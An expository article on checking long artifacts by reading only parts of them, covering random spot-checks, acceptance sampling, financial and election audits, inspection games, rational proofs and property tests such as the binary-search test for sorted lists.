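# Checking Long Artifacts Without Reading Them in Full: Sampling, Property Testing and Probabilistically Checkable Proofs

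## Why does checking normally take as long as reading?

Sublinear checking is the study of how to judge a long object, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof, a dataset or a written report, while reading only a small part of it. It is a branch of theoretical computer science that grew out of work around 1990 on testing programs and verifying proofs, and it uses ideas from statistics, coding theory and cryptography. The field exists because anyone who wants to be certain that a long object contains no mistakes has to read all of it, so an object twice as long takes twice the effort to check.

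Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, posed the question using mathematical proofs too long for one person to check. Their examples included the Four Color Theorem (four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ), whose proof ended with a computer run of up to two weeks, and the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, whose proof by a large team filled an estimated 15,000 pages. Their hardest case was a tape said to hold the correct output of some huge computation. Rerunning the computation won't reveal a systematic fault that occurs both times. They wanted one small, reliable computer to monitor many fast, unreliable supercomputers, and they showed that under certain conditions it can do so in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's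 length.

### Terms, and a report of 10,000 claims

Suppose a report contains 10,000 factual claims (dates, measurements, attributions), each of which someone could check separately. The report is the *artifact*, the long object to be checked. The theory treats it as a string of n symbols or a list of n units, so here n is 10,000. The *producer* is whoever made the report, such as a research team or a language model, and is not trusted. The *checker* is the trusted party that must accept or reject the report but has little time. The checker makes a *query* when it reads one chosen position, which here means looking up one claim and finding out whether it is true. A *sublinear* checker makes a number of queries that grows more slowly than n, so it leaves most of a long artifact unread.

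Two terms describe how far to trust the verdict. *Completeness* is the guarantee that the checker accepts a correct artifact, honestly presented. *Soundness error* is the largest probability with which the checker accepts something it should reject. This maximum covers every report the checker should reject, including one from a producer that knows everything about the checker's method except the outcome of its coin flips. A checker that always reads only the first 1,000 claims has a soundness error of 1, because the producer can put a falsehood at claim 1,001.

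The last term is *ε-far*. An artifact is ε-far from correct if at least a fraction ε of it would have to change to make it correct. With ε at 1%, the report is ε-far when 100 or more of its claims are false. This measure is based on the number of changes needed, which can be much smaller than the number of visible conflicts. Suppose a list that should be in increasing order reads 10,000, 1, 2, 3 and so on to 9,999. The first entry is out of order with every other entry, but changing that one entry fixes the list.

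Distance also depends on how the artifact is written down, as Goldreich stresses in *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing*. If a report has 10,000 claims and 1.5 million characters, a single wrong digit is an error in one claim out of 10,000, or one character out of 1.5 million. Saying that a report is "99% correct" is therefore meaningless without specifying the unit.

### The single-error argument

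Checking takes as long as reading if there is even one correct artifact that a single wrong symbol, at any position, would make wrong. A checker that skipped a position in that artifact would miss an error there.

Suppose all n claims in a report are true, and a checker reads at most q of them. The checker may choose positions in order, at random, or adaptively, using earlier answers to choose each query. If we fix the outcomes of its coin flips for now, its procedure is deterministic. On the true report, it reads some set of at most q claims and, by completeness, accepts.

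Now we make one randomly chosen claim false. If that claim lies outside the set, the checker's first query returns the same answer as before, so its second query is also the same, and so on until the checker accepts again. Adaptivity doesn't help, because the queries can change only after the checker reads the false claim, and by then it has found the error. The chance that the error falls outside a set of q positions is 1 − q/n, or higher if the checker stops early. This holds for every outcome of the coin flips, so it holds for the checker as a whole.

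For the report of 10,000 claims, a checker that reads 100 of them misses the one false claim 99% of the time. The chance of a miss is still 90% if it reads 1,000 claims and 50% if it reads 5,000. To reduce the chance to 1%, it has to read 9,900 claims, almost the whole report. These figures are averages over the possible positions of the false claim, so for at least one position the chance of a miss is at least as high as the average, and a producer that knows the checker's method can put the false claim there. For a report of n claims, a soundness error of at most δ therefore requires the number of claims read, q, to be at least (1 − δ)n.

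Allowing the checker to make mistakes in both directions reduces the required reading by only a constant factor. If it may reject a true report with probability δ, it still accepts the spoiled one with probability at least 1 − δ − q/n on average. Keeping that probability to at most δ requires q, the number of claims read, to be at least (1 − 2δ)n. A checker allowed to be wrong one time in three must therefore still read a third of the report, or 3,334 claims. The *Week 2 supplementary note* from a University of Waterloo course proves the same bound in a more general form. In *Lecture 11*, Mittal gives a version of the argument for searching an unordered list and notes that it also applies to any question that has some input where changing any single position flips the answer. Mittal also shows that a quantum computer, which can query many positions in superposition, lowers the requirement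 to the order of √n, but no further.

For many questions, a single unread entry could change the answer. Raskhodnikova's *Sublinear Algorithms* uses the simplest of these as a teaching example, which is whether a string of zeros and ones is all zeros. Checking that a report is free of error is the same problem if we mark each true claim 0 and each false claim 1. Rubinfeld and Shapira's *Sublinear Time Algorithms* gives the example of checking whether a list is in increasing order, where any entry the algorithm skips could be the one out of order.

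Asking for an estimate instead of a yes or no does not always avoid the problem either. In *Sublinear-time algorithms*, Czumaj and Sohler consider the average of n numbers, nearly all of them 1 and a few of them n − 1. If a budget has 10,000 lines and every entry is 1 except for a single 9,999, that entry roughly doubles the average. A checker must read a large share of the lines to be confident of having seen it.

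### Positions, machine time and human time

The argument measures checking by the number of positions read. In ordinary speech, "checking time" conflates this number with the time a machine spends and the time a person spends, though the three can differ by many orders of magnitude. Raskhodnikova lists queries and running time as separate resources. Goldreich remarks that research on property testing, which distinguishes correct objects from ε-far ones, has mostly counted queries and treated running time as secondary.

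*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) offers a real counterpart to the report of 10,000 claims. It studies how to verify research reports written by language models. Each report can contain hundreds of claims. An automatic verifier searches the literature and returns a verdict with its reasons. Running on GPT-4.1, it read about 517,000 tokens (fragments of words) for each claim, at a cost of $1.16 per claim.

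The cost of machine checking still grows linearly with n, but $11,600 for 10,000 claims is small for a report that matters. Checking related claims ten at a time would cost $2,100, though this variant's accuracy on Huang and colleagues' benchmark was 76.3%, compared with 83.4% for the full version. Simpler checks cost almost nothing. At 25 words a claim, the whole report is about 1.5 megabytes of text, and an ordinary computer can scan that in milliseconds to confirm that every table adds up. Machines can also check claims in parallel, with a thousand processes taking ten claims each.

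Cheap verdicts can be wrong, of course. At 83.4% accuracy some 1,700 of the 10,000 would be. A full machine pass settles the question only where a program can decide each unit reliably, as it can for arithmetic or for the steps of a formal proof. In those cases the linear rule is often no great burden, and the sensible thing is to let the machine read everything. (The supercomputers of 1991 are an exception, because there even one repetition of the work was a serious expense.)

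People read more slowly, and nobody has found a way to speed them up much. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At the average rate, the report's 250,000 words take 17 and a half hours. Reading faster than 1,000 words a minute is impossible without severe loss of understanding, and even at that speed the report would take more than four hours.

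That is the time to read the claims, and checking them takes longer. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to check 944 claims, or about 25 minutes a claim. At that pace, the 10,000 claims would occupy one person for two working years. This is probably high for a single pass over a typical report, because the 400 hours include three later rounds in which experts re-examined disputed verdicts, and the sampling favoured important and risky claims. The first round took about two thirds of the experts' time, which suggests something like 2,800 hours for one pass. At the experts' average pay of $30 an hour, that would cost about $83,000, compared with $11,600 for the machine.

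The extra money doesn't buy certainty either. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the others, and doctoral researchers working alone, within their own specialties, judged only 60.8% of them correctly. In a pilot, annotators' attention faded over long sessions. A second opinion helped less than hoped, because an annotator from a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first. When the experts instead audited the verdicts and reasons of successively stronger verifiers, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The single-error argument assumes that a query always reveals whether the position contains an error. Human readers often misjudge what they check, so even reading everything may miss errors.

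The time people have for checking also does not grow when producers speed up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company through 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before merging. The company had set out to double its output per engineer with AI tools, and after ten months it roughly had. The load on each reviewer doubled too. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The study found no rise in reverted changes or later fixes, so it is not evidence that quality fell, and it covers a single firm that was unusually keen on AI. The company could buy more machine review as output grew, but its reviewers had limited hours and gave each change less attention.

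### What the argument assumes

The linear rule depends on four assumptions, and each way of escaping it drops at least one of them. Randomness alone is not enough, since the argument for the rule already allows for a checker that flips any number of coins.

- Every error counts. One false claim in 10,000 makes the report wrong, and the checker must tell that report from a perfect one. A reader content to know that the report is not ε-far from correct, for some ε chosen beforehand, is asking an easier question.

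- The format is given. The checker takes the artifact as it finds it, in whatever order and notation the producer happened to use. Format can matter a great deal: Czumaj and Sohler point out that finding a number in a sorted array takes about log n steps, around 14 for 10,000 entries, where an unsorted one may require looking at them all. Somebody has to do the sorting first, and the checker has to be able to rely on it.

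- The producer adds nothing. It hands over the report and no further material that would make mistakes easier to find. Babai and colleagues asked the unreliable party to work "just a little harder" so that the reliable one could do far less.

- The checker works alone. It puts no questions to the producer, sets no second party to catch the first in a contradiction, and has only its own queries to go on.

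## How much does a random spot-check catch?

A checker that can tolerate a few errors doesn't have to follow the linear rule, because a random sample is enough. If it only has to tell a correct report from one that is ε-far from correct, the number of claims it must read depends on ε and on how often the checker may be wrong, but not on the length of the report.

### The sampling rule

Suppose a fraction ε of the units is bad and the checker picks one unit at random. That unit is good with probability 1 − ε. If the checker makes t independent picks, all of them are good with probability (1 − ε)^t, and then it sees nothing wrong. To keep this miss probability at or below δ, it needs

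t ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

The denominator is slightly larger than ε, so ln(1/δ)/ε picks are always enough. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the exact formula gives 299 picks and the shortcut gives 300.

| Share of bad units (ε) | Picks for a 10% chance of a miss | Picks for a 5% chance | Picks for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
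| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These numbers are the same for a report of 10,000 claims and for one of ten million. At the pace of the experts in Huang and colleagues' study, checking a sample of 299 takes about 84 hours, compared with 2,800 for all 10,000 claims. Cutting the chance of a miss from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more picks, but every tenfold cut in ε, to detect rarer errors, takes ten times as many.

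The bottom row corresponds to a single false claim among 10,000. The formula gives more picks than the report has claims because independent picks can repeat. A checker that never reads the same claim twice needs about 2,590 readings, rather than 2,995, to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of ten false claims in 10,000. For a single false claim it needs 9,500, which follows the linear rule. If it stops at 299, its chance of finding that claim is 3%.

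If at least 1% of a report's claims are false, a random sample of 299 claims will include a false one at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that a report with a clean sample is 95% likely to have fewer than 1% false claims, because that probability also depends on how common bad reports are. Suppose nine in ten of the reports being checked have exactly 1% false claims and the rest have none. Nearly a third of the reports that pass will then have 1% false claims.

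### What the rule takes for granted

The formula assumes that the checker can judge each unit without looking at the others. Checkers can mostly do this with dates, measurements and the steps of a long computation, since they can rerun a few steps at random. But one wrong step in 10,000 may ruin the final result, and a sample of 299 will probably miss it.

The checker's judgments also have to be right. If 1% of claims are false and the checker recognises only 60% of the false claims it reads, each pick has a 0.6% chance of exposing one, so it needs 498 picks instead of 299. Wrongly flagging true claims does more damage. A checker that flags 5% of true claims would raise about 15 false alarms in 299 picks from a flawless report. Huang and colleagues' method of hiding claims with known answers among the real ones is one way to measure both rates.

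Larger samples don't help against a kind of falsehood that the checker never recognises. Auditors call this nonsampling risk. It would remain even if they examined every item, so *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, requires them to manage it through planning and supervision.

The producer must finish the artifact before the checker draws the sample, and must be unable to predict the draw. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe how officials who audit vote counts keep the draw unpredictable. Several people roll dice or contribute digits, so one honest participant can stop the others from rigging the result. The digits seed a public random-number generator, which any observer can rerun to confirm which ballots the auditors should pull. Lindeman and Stark advise against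 letting officials choose ballots "arbitrarily", but the PCAOB accepts haphazard selection in some tests, even though no formula can give the probability that such a sample misses an error.

A producer might also fail to supply the evidence for a sampled unit. When auditors test whether a company's staff followed its internal controls, the PCAOB tells them to ordinarily count such a unit as a failure. Without a rule like this, a producer could hide an error by withholding the evidence.

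### Rare, missing and contradictory claims

A uniform sample gives every unit the same chance of selection, regardless of how much depends on it. The study by He and colleagues includes 196,212 software changes. If 1% of them, nearly 2,000, were faulty, a random review of 299 would very probably find at least one. But if a single change had opened a serious security hole, the sample would have only a 0.15% chance of including it.

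Spot-checks miss omissions for a different reason. A report that leaves out every unfavourable study may contain 10,000 true claims, and any sample of them will be clean. PCAOB notes that, in accounting, no sample of recorded debts can reveal an unrecorded one. Its remedy is to sample from a source where the missing items would appear. An auditor who suspects unrecorded sales starts from shipping documents and looks for each one in the accounts. Someone checking a report could likewise start from an independent list of relevant studies and see which ones the report covers.

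A random spot-check can easily miss a contradiction because the sample has to include both conflicting units. If two particular claims in a report of 10,000 conflict, and neither looks wrong alone, a random sample of 299 claims has only a 0.09% chance of containing both. Finding such conflicts takes tests designed to check relations between units.

To catch rare severe errors, checkers usually weight each unit by how much harm an error there would do, then pick units with probability proportional to weight. The formula still works if ε stands for the bad units' share of the total weight. Suppose 100 crucial claims in the report have weight 100 each and the other 9,900 have weight 1. A single false crucial claim then has a 78% chance of turning up in 299 picks, compared with 3% under uniform sampling. Minor errors become easier to miss. If 100 of the minor claims are false, the chance of catching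 at least one drops from 95% to 78%.

An even better plan in this example is to read all 100 crucial claims and use the remaining 199 picks on the rest. This catches any false crucial claim the checker can recognise and gives an 87% chance of catching at least one of the 100 false minor ones. The weighted sample does worse because it often picks crucial claims that have already been read. Similarly, the PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they are unwilling to accept any sampling risk, such as one whose misstatement could by itself exceed the tolerable amount, and to sample only from the remaining items. Weighting makes more sense when importance declines gradually and there are too many important items to read them all.

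Either way, the checker has to set the weights itself, because a producer that decides which claims count as minor can put its falsehoods in those claims.

### Acceptance sampling in manufacturing

Buyers of manufactured goods have long worked with these trade-offs. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the standard sampling tables to the US Army in the early 1940s. The tables became a military standard in 1950, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted them with minor changes in 1974. The latest ISO edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), covers records and administrative procedures as well as physical products.

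A basic sampling plan consists of a sample size and an *acceptance number*, the largest number of defective items the buyer will tolerate in the sample. Rejecting a lot (a batch of goods) over a single defect is often too harsh. In the report example, a checker that sampled 299 claims and rejected the report if any were false would reject about a quarter of reports with only ten false claims in 10,000. *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, part of an online textbook, works through a plan for lots of 1,000 items in which the buyer inspects 134 and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. Lots with 1% defective pass 97% of the time, and lots with 5% defective pass 8% of the time. Inspecting about 50 items and allowing no defects would protect the buyer equally well against the 5% lots, but it would reject about 40% of the 1% lots instead of 3%.

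Sampling in stages can reduce the number of items inspected. In the textbook's two-stage version, the buyer inspects 88 items, accepts the lot if it finds at most one defect and rejects it if it finds four or more. Otherwise it inspects another 88 and accepts the lot if the two samples together have at most four defects. Clearly good or bad lots usually need only the first stage, and the buyer's risk is essentially unchanged.

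Another option is to inspect every item of a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. This limits the average defect rate after inspection, whatever the supplier sends. For lots of 2,000, with 50 items inspected and up to two defects allowed, the limit is about 2.7%. Good lots have few defects, and very bad ones nearly always fail and get a full inspection, so the average is highest for lots in between.

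Both standards are designed for a long series of lots, and the strictness of inspection depends on the supplier's record. The rules in the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) are as follows:

- Inspection starts at a normal level and tightens if two lots out of five or fewer in a row fail.
- It returns to normal once five lots in a row pass.
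- If five lots fail under tightened inspection, acceptance by sampling stops until the supplier has taken corrective action.
- Ten passes in a row can earn lighter inspection, provided the samples contained few defects and production is steady.

The 2026 edition also lets suppliers with consistently good quality skip inspection on some randomly chosen lots. ISO says the scheme aims to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer by rejecting lots.

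The military standard also sorts defects into critical, major and minor. Critical defects are likely to endanger people or disable a major system. A buyer can set different limits for different groups of defects. The standard's plans do not cover permitted defect rates below 0.01%, where the sampling formula would require tens of thousands of items.

Past quality is useful evidence only if the process stays the same. ISO intends its scheme for lots from one producer using one production process, and treats each process separately. A language model that writes similar reports every day might count as one process, but by the same logic a new version is a new process and should start again at normal inspection. A single long report has no record of past quality.

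### Financial audits

In one of PCAOB's examples, an auditor wants to know whether staff failed to apply a control, such as a required approval, in more than 5% of cases. If a sample of 60 shows no failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is acceptably low, because with a true failure rate of 5%, a sample that size would be clean only 4.6% of the time. Two failures may be too many, because at the same rate a sample of 60 would show two or fewer about 42% of the time. The size of the population has "virtually no effect" on the sample size unless the population is very small. Auditors also use small samples partly because they have other evidence.

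Auditors project the monetary errors they find in a sample onto the whole set. If a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 contains overstatements totaling $3,000, the estimate for all 1,000 is $60,000. They compare this estimate with the largest misstatement they could tolerate, leaving some room for sampling error. Fraud calls for a wider investigation than a mistake of the same amount.

A simple model accounts for the other evidence by treating the overall risk of missing a material misstatement as the product of four risks: that the misstatement arises, that the company's own controls miss it, that the auditor's broader analysis misses it, and that the sample misses it. Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and sets the first three risks at 100%, 50% and 30%. The sample can then have a 33% chance of missing the misstatement. In the formula above, with ε at 5%, this reduces the sample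 from 59 items to 22. PCAOB cautions that the model is not meant as a complete formula. The reduction also depends on the accuracy of the auditor's estimates for the other safeguards, and multiplying the risks assumes that those safeguards don't all fail on the same misstatement.

### Election audits

In a risk-limiting audit of an election, auditors keep sampling paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If that evidence never comes, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a limit of 10%, the audit corrects a wrong outcome at least 90% of the time, whether the cause was a software bug or deliberate fraud.

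In the type of election audit that needs the fewest ballots, auditors compare a random selection of paper ballots with the voting system's record of how it read each one. At a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule lets auditors stop after 4.8/m ballots if all of them match, where m is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast.

Misreading one ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so the outcome can be wrong only if at least a fraction m/2 of the ballots are misread. Putting ε = m/2 and δ = 10% into the shortcut gives ln(10)/(m/2), or about 4.6/m. The audit uses slightly more, about 4.8/m, so that it can continue after a discrepancy without starting over. Auditors must therefore check 96 ballots for a 5% lead and 2,400 for a 0.2% lead. If they find one misreading that added one vote to the winner's 5% lead, they must check 124 ballots instead of 96.

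Officials in Merced County, California, tried this in November 2011 on a mayoral race with a lead of 192 votes among 7,120 ballots. The county's system could not report how it had read each ballot, so a doctoral student scanned images of the ballots with his own software. The auditors posted his readings online before the draw so that nobody could alter them unnoticed. Four people supplied two random digits each. The auditors checked 198 ballots, found that all of them matched his readings, and stopped.

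When no record of each ballot exists, auditors can only tally the votes in the sample. They keep a running score that starts at 1, rises with each vote for the reported winner and falls with each other vote. If the winner reportedly received 60%, each vote for the winner multiplies the score by 1.18 and each other vote multiplies it by 0.82. The audit stops if the score passes 9.9, as it would after 14 votes in a row for the winner, and a score below 0.011 triggers a full count. Lindeman and Stark expect the audit to take 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, but 3,860 if it is 52%. In California's 2008 presidential contest, with 13.7 million ballots and a winner on 61%, roughly 97 would have been enough.

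When the vote is split 52% to 48%, the comparison method needs only about 120 ballots, while the tallying method needs 3,860. The comparison method requires the producer to record each ballot, but the checker can then look for mismatches instead of estimating a close vote share. Neither method works without intact paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark write that the audit may be "mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody added, removed or altered ballots.

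Elections also provide a natural choice of ε, because the lead determines how many errors it would take to change the result. A checker could choose ε for a report in the same way, by asking how many of its claims would have to be false before its conclusion failed. If the conclusion averages thousands of measurements, that number may be in the hundreds, and a modest sample is informative. If the conclusion rests on a single claim, the checker should read that claim instead of sampling.

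### Producers that respond to penalties

So far we have assumed that the number of errors is fixed before the check. But a producer that expects a check might decide not to cheat. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the mathematics of this situation. The research began with arms control in the 1960s and has spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

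In the simplest case, a producer gains g by cheating and incurs a penalty P if the checker catches it, which happens with probability p. Cheating yields g − pP on average, so the producer does better by being honest when pP is greater than g. If the producer also loses its gain when caught, the condition becomes p(P + g) > g, which is slightly easier to meet.

The checker also chooses whether to inspect. Suppose it loses c whenever it inspects and a larger amount L whenever cheating goes undetected, and that an inspection always exposes cheating. If it always inspected, the producer would be honest and the inspections would be wasted, but if it never inspected, the producer would cheat. In equilibrium, the checker inspects with probability g/P, the producer cheats with probability c/L, and the checker loses c on average.

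The checker can do better by announcing an inspection rate slightly above g/P and sticking to it. The producer then prefers honesty, and the checker's average cost falls to about (g/P)·c. In a talk on a version of the game played over many periods, von Stengel described how an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a randomized strategy. Keeping the commitment is hard once every inspection comes back clean, but using a public dice roll to decide when to inspect helps.

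A spot-check with penalties can therefore deter errors that it would almost certainly miss. Reading 299 claims out of 10,000 catches a single false claim 3% of the time, so a penalty of 34 times the gain makes that falsehood unprofitable. A flat penalty of this size would not deter falsification on a larger scale, because a producer that falsified 1,000 claims would collect 1,000 gains and lose only 34. If the penalty is 34 gains for *each* false claim found, every additional falsehood costs more on average than it brings in.

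### Paying for the right answer

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, design the payment so that the producer earns the most, on average, by telling the truth. Their main example is counting the true-or-false settings of a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. With m variables there are 2^m settings, too many to try when m is large, but testing one is quick. The producer states the count. The checker then tests one random setting and pays according to Brier's rule, which was originally devised for scoring forecasts.

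The same method works on a report. The producer states that a share s of the claims is true, and the checker looks up one claim at random. It pays

- 2s − s² − (1 − s)² + 1 if the claim is true;
- 2(1 − s) − s² − (1 − s)² + 1 if it is false.

The payment is always between 0 and 2. If the real share is r, stating s instead lowers the expected payment by 2(s − r)², so a single lookup is enough to make the honest answer, r, the most profitable. Azar and Micali emphasise that the checker has not verified that answer. It has to trust that the producer knows the answer and wants the money. It also learns only how many claims are false, not which ones.

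The method's weakness is that a small lie costs the producer very little. Suppose the maximum payment is $100 and 99% of the claims are true. A producer that reports 100% earns, on average, one cent less than it would by reporting 99%. Making that exaggeration cost $100 would require a maximum payment of $1 million. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) studies the *utility gap*, the least that a producer loses by misreporting. The method also pays too much for lazy answers. A producer that always answers 50% receives $75 without doing any work, and if it can answer many such questions in the time an honest producer needs for one, it earns more than the honest producer.

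The method extends to computations with many steps. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* (Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, 2024) describes an earlier protocol in which the checker follows one random path back through a computation. Suppose the computation determines whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones by combining the bits in pairs over ten levels. The producer states the final answer and the two values that went into it. The checker confirms that these two values give the answer, picks one at random, and asks for the two values behind it. After ten rounds, the checker reaches a single input bit, which it reads for itself.

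If the final answer is false, at least one of the two values behind it must be false, and the same applies at every level. The checker therefore picks a false value with probability at least one half at each level, and catches the lie with probability at least 1/1,024 overall. By the single-error argument, a checker that reads one bit cannot do much better. To make lying unprofitable, the reward a producer forfeits when caught must be more than 1,024 times what it gains by lying. Campanelli and colleagues extend the approach to all polynomial-time computations under a cryptographic assumption.

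Azar and Micali note that the producer need not care about money, as long as it chooses its output to maximise the expected score. A language model trained on such a score could qualify, to the extent that training makes it maximise the score. A small difference in expected score between a true answer and a nearly true one would be as much of a problem for the model as it is with cash payments.

### Where deterrence fails

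A penalty can't be larger than what the producer has to lose. If one false claim is worth $10 million and the checker reads 3% of the report, the penalty has to be more than $330 million to deter the producer. Against a company worth $50 million, the checker would need at least a 20% chance of finding the claim, which means reading 2,000 claims out of 10,000. If the gain is larger than everything the company owns, even certain detection doesn't deter the company, unless the checker can take back the gain or block the report before anyone relies on it.

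The condition pP > g also leaves out the harm to everyone else. An engineer who skips a safety calculation may save an afternoon and cause a collapse. A modest penalty outweighs the time saved, but engineers also make honest mistakes, which a penalty prevents only by making them more careful. Penalties do little to deter producers that are anonymous, bankrupt or about to leave the business. In all these cases the checker cannot rely on the penalty and has to find the error. When a single error is enough to do the damage, a random sample of the original text is a poor way to find it.

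## Which properties of the whole can be tested from a few places?

A spot-check judges each unit by itself, but much of what people want to know about a long artifact depends on how its units relate to each other. For example, a checker has to compare entries to tell whether a list is out of order or a dataset contains duplicates. *Property testing* studies when a checker can answer such questions after reading a few positions.

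### The definition

A *property* is a set of objects, such as all lists of n numbers in increasing order. A *property tester* is a randomized algorithm that can query any position of an object. In the definition that Rubinfeld and Shapira give, it must

- accept with probability at least 2/3 if the object has the property;
- reject with probability at least 2/3 if the object is ε-far from having it.

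The figure of 2/3 is arbitrary, because the checker can repeat the test and take the majority verdict. Many testers have *one-sided error*, meaning they never reject an object that has the property. Three runs of such a tester cut the chance of missing an ε-far object from 1/3 to 1/27.

If an object lacks the property but is not ε-far from having it, the tester may either accept or reject it. Blais and Rubinfeld (2015), in *Something for (Almost) Nothing*, attribute the efficiency of property testers to this leeway. It also lets testers avoid the single-error argument, since an object with one wrong symbol is usually close enough to having the property that either verdict is allowed.

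The random spot-check is a tester for the property "every unit is good". For this property, being ε-far means that a fraction ε of the units is bad, so random picks soon find one. For a relation between units, ε measures how many entries would have to change to satisfy it, but the checker still doesn't know where to look. The tester's designer has to find a small local check that *every* ε-far object fails often. If such an object fails each run with probability at least p, then ln(1/δ)/p runs are enough, by the same calculation as before.

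### Two tests of order that fail

Comparing randomly chosen entries with their next neighbours can miss that a long list is far from being in increasing order. Suppose a list of a million numbers runs from 500,001 to 1,000,000 and then from 1 to 500,000. Only one of its 999,999 neighbouring pairs is out of order, so 299 random comparisons miss the problem 99.97% of the time. Yet at least half its entries would have to change to put the list in order. Each entry in the first half is larger than the entry 500,000 places after it, and at least one entry in each of these 500,000 separate pairs has to change.

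Comparing the entries at two random positions shows almost immediately that that list is unsorted, because half of all pairs are out of order. But this check fails on the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on. Half of its entries also have to change, one in each swapped pair, but only one in a million of its pairs is out of order. Raskhodnikova uses short lists of both kinds to show students why the obvious tests don't work.

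Running both checks doesn't solve the problem. If you cut the sorted list into blocks of 1,000 entries and swap each odd-numbered block with the one after it, the result is still half wrong, but only 0.05% of neighbouring pairs and 0.1% of all pairs are out of order. A checker that made 299 comparisons of each kind would accept it 64% of the time.

### The binary-search test

Ergün, Kannan and colleagues solved the problem in *Spot-Checkers* (1999) using binary search, the usual way to look something up in a sorted list. A binary search reads the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats this on the other half. Their test picks a random position, reads the value there, and searches for that value as if the list were sorted. The test rejects the list if the search ends anywhere but the original position.

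In a sorted list, every search succeeds. (If values repeat, the checker can break ties by position.) To see why a badly disordered list fails, call an entry *findable* if the search for its value ends at its own position. Take two findable entries, x and y, with x earlier in the list. Both searches start at the middle and read the same entries until they diverge. Let z be the last entry they both read. Since x comes before y, the search for x either stopped at z or went left, and the search for y either stopped at z or went right. A search goes left only if its target is smaller than z, and right only if its target is larger. The two searches can't both have stopped at z, so x is smaller than y.

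The findable entries therefore form an increasing sequence. Changing only the unfindable entries would sort the list, because each could copy the value of the nearest findable entry before it, or of the first findable entry if none comes before it. So a list that is ε-far from sorted has at least εn unfindable entries, and each random search fails with probability at least ε.

With ε at 1%, 299 searches detect such a list at least 95% of the time. Each search of a million-entry list reads at most 20 entries, so the whole test reads at most 5,980, or 0.6% of the list. For a billion entries, the maximum is 30 reads per search and 8,970 in total.

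A faulty sorting program might output a million numbers that are in order but have nothing to do with its input. Ergün and colleagues therefore add a second check, which picks random entries from the input and looks them up in the output, again by binary search.

### Nearly sorted lists

The test's verdict on a list with very few errors can depend on where the errors are. If a list contains the numbers from 1 to a million in order, except that the middle entry has been changed to 0, every search for a number in the first half reads the 0, goes right and fails. The test almost certainly rejects this list, even though one correction would repair it. If the 0 is at the very end instead, almost every search succeeds and the test nearly always accepts. The definition allows both verdicts because neither list is 1%-far from sorted.

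Long artifacts are rarely perfect, so in practice it matters whether a tester is *tolerant*, meaning that it also accepts objects that are close enough to having the property. Tolerant testing can be much harder than ordinary testing. Fischer and Fortnow constructed properties that a checker can test with a constant number of queries, but cannot test tolerantly with any constant number.

### Why the cost grows with the logarithm

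Ergün and colleagues also proved that any test of order based on comparing entries needs a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as log n. The swapped blocks suggest why, since an adversary can set the distance between most of the out-of-order pairs by choosing the block length. A list of a million entries has about 20 distance scales (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). A test that makes far fewer than 20 comparisons must miss some of these scales, and the adversary can put the disorder there. Binary search avoids this problem because its steps cover every scale.

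The same logarithmic limit applies to testers that do more than compare entries. Raskhodnikova gives the exact order of growth as log(εn)/ε, so the binary-search test is close to the best possible. Testing order takes few queries, but the number still depends on length, unlike in a spot-check of separate units.

### Duplicates and clusters

Testing other properties of lists requires reading different numbers of entries. To test whether all the records in a dataset are distinct, Ergün and colleagues draw a random sample and look for repeats within it. The sample must grow roughly as the square root of the number of records. If a million records include 10,000 duplicated pairs, the checker needs to read about 17,300 records for a 95% chance of drawing both members of at least one pair. If the dataset were sorted, duplicates would be next to each other, and 299 random comparisons of neighbours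 would give the same chance of finding a pair.

The same calculation applies to contradictions in a report. If 10,000 claims include 100 contradictory pairs, a random sample of about 1,730 claims will contain both sides of at least one contradiction about 95% of the time. The checker must then find it among about 1.5 million possible pairs, and the number of queries doesn't include this work. *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova, 2025) began a systematic study of how the number of queries relates to running time.

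Some properties of datasets can be tested with a number of samples that doesn't depend on n. Blais and Rubinfeld describe a test of whether a set of points fits into k clusters, each with a diameter of at most d. The checker draws random points and makes a point a new centre whenever it is more than d from every existing centre. It rejects if it ever has more than k centres. A rejection is always correct, because k + 1 points that are all more than d apart can't fit into k such clusters.

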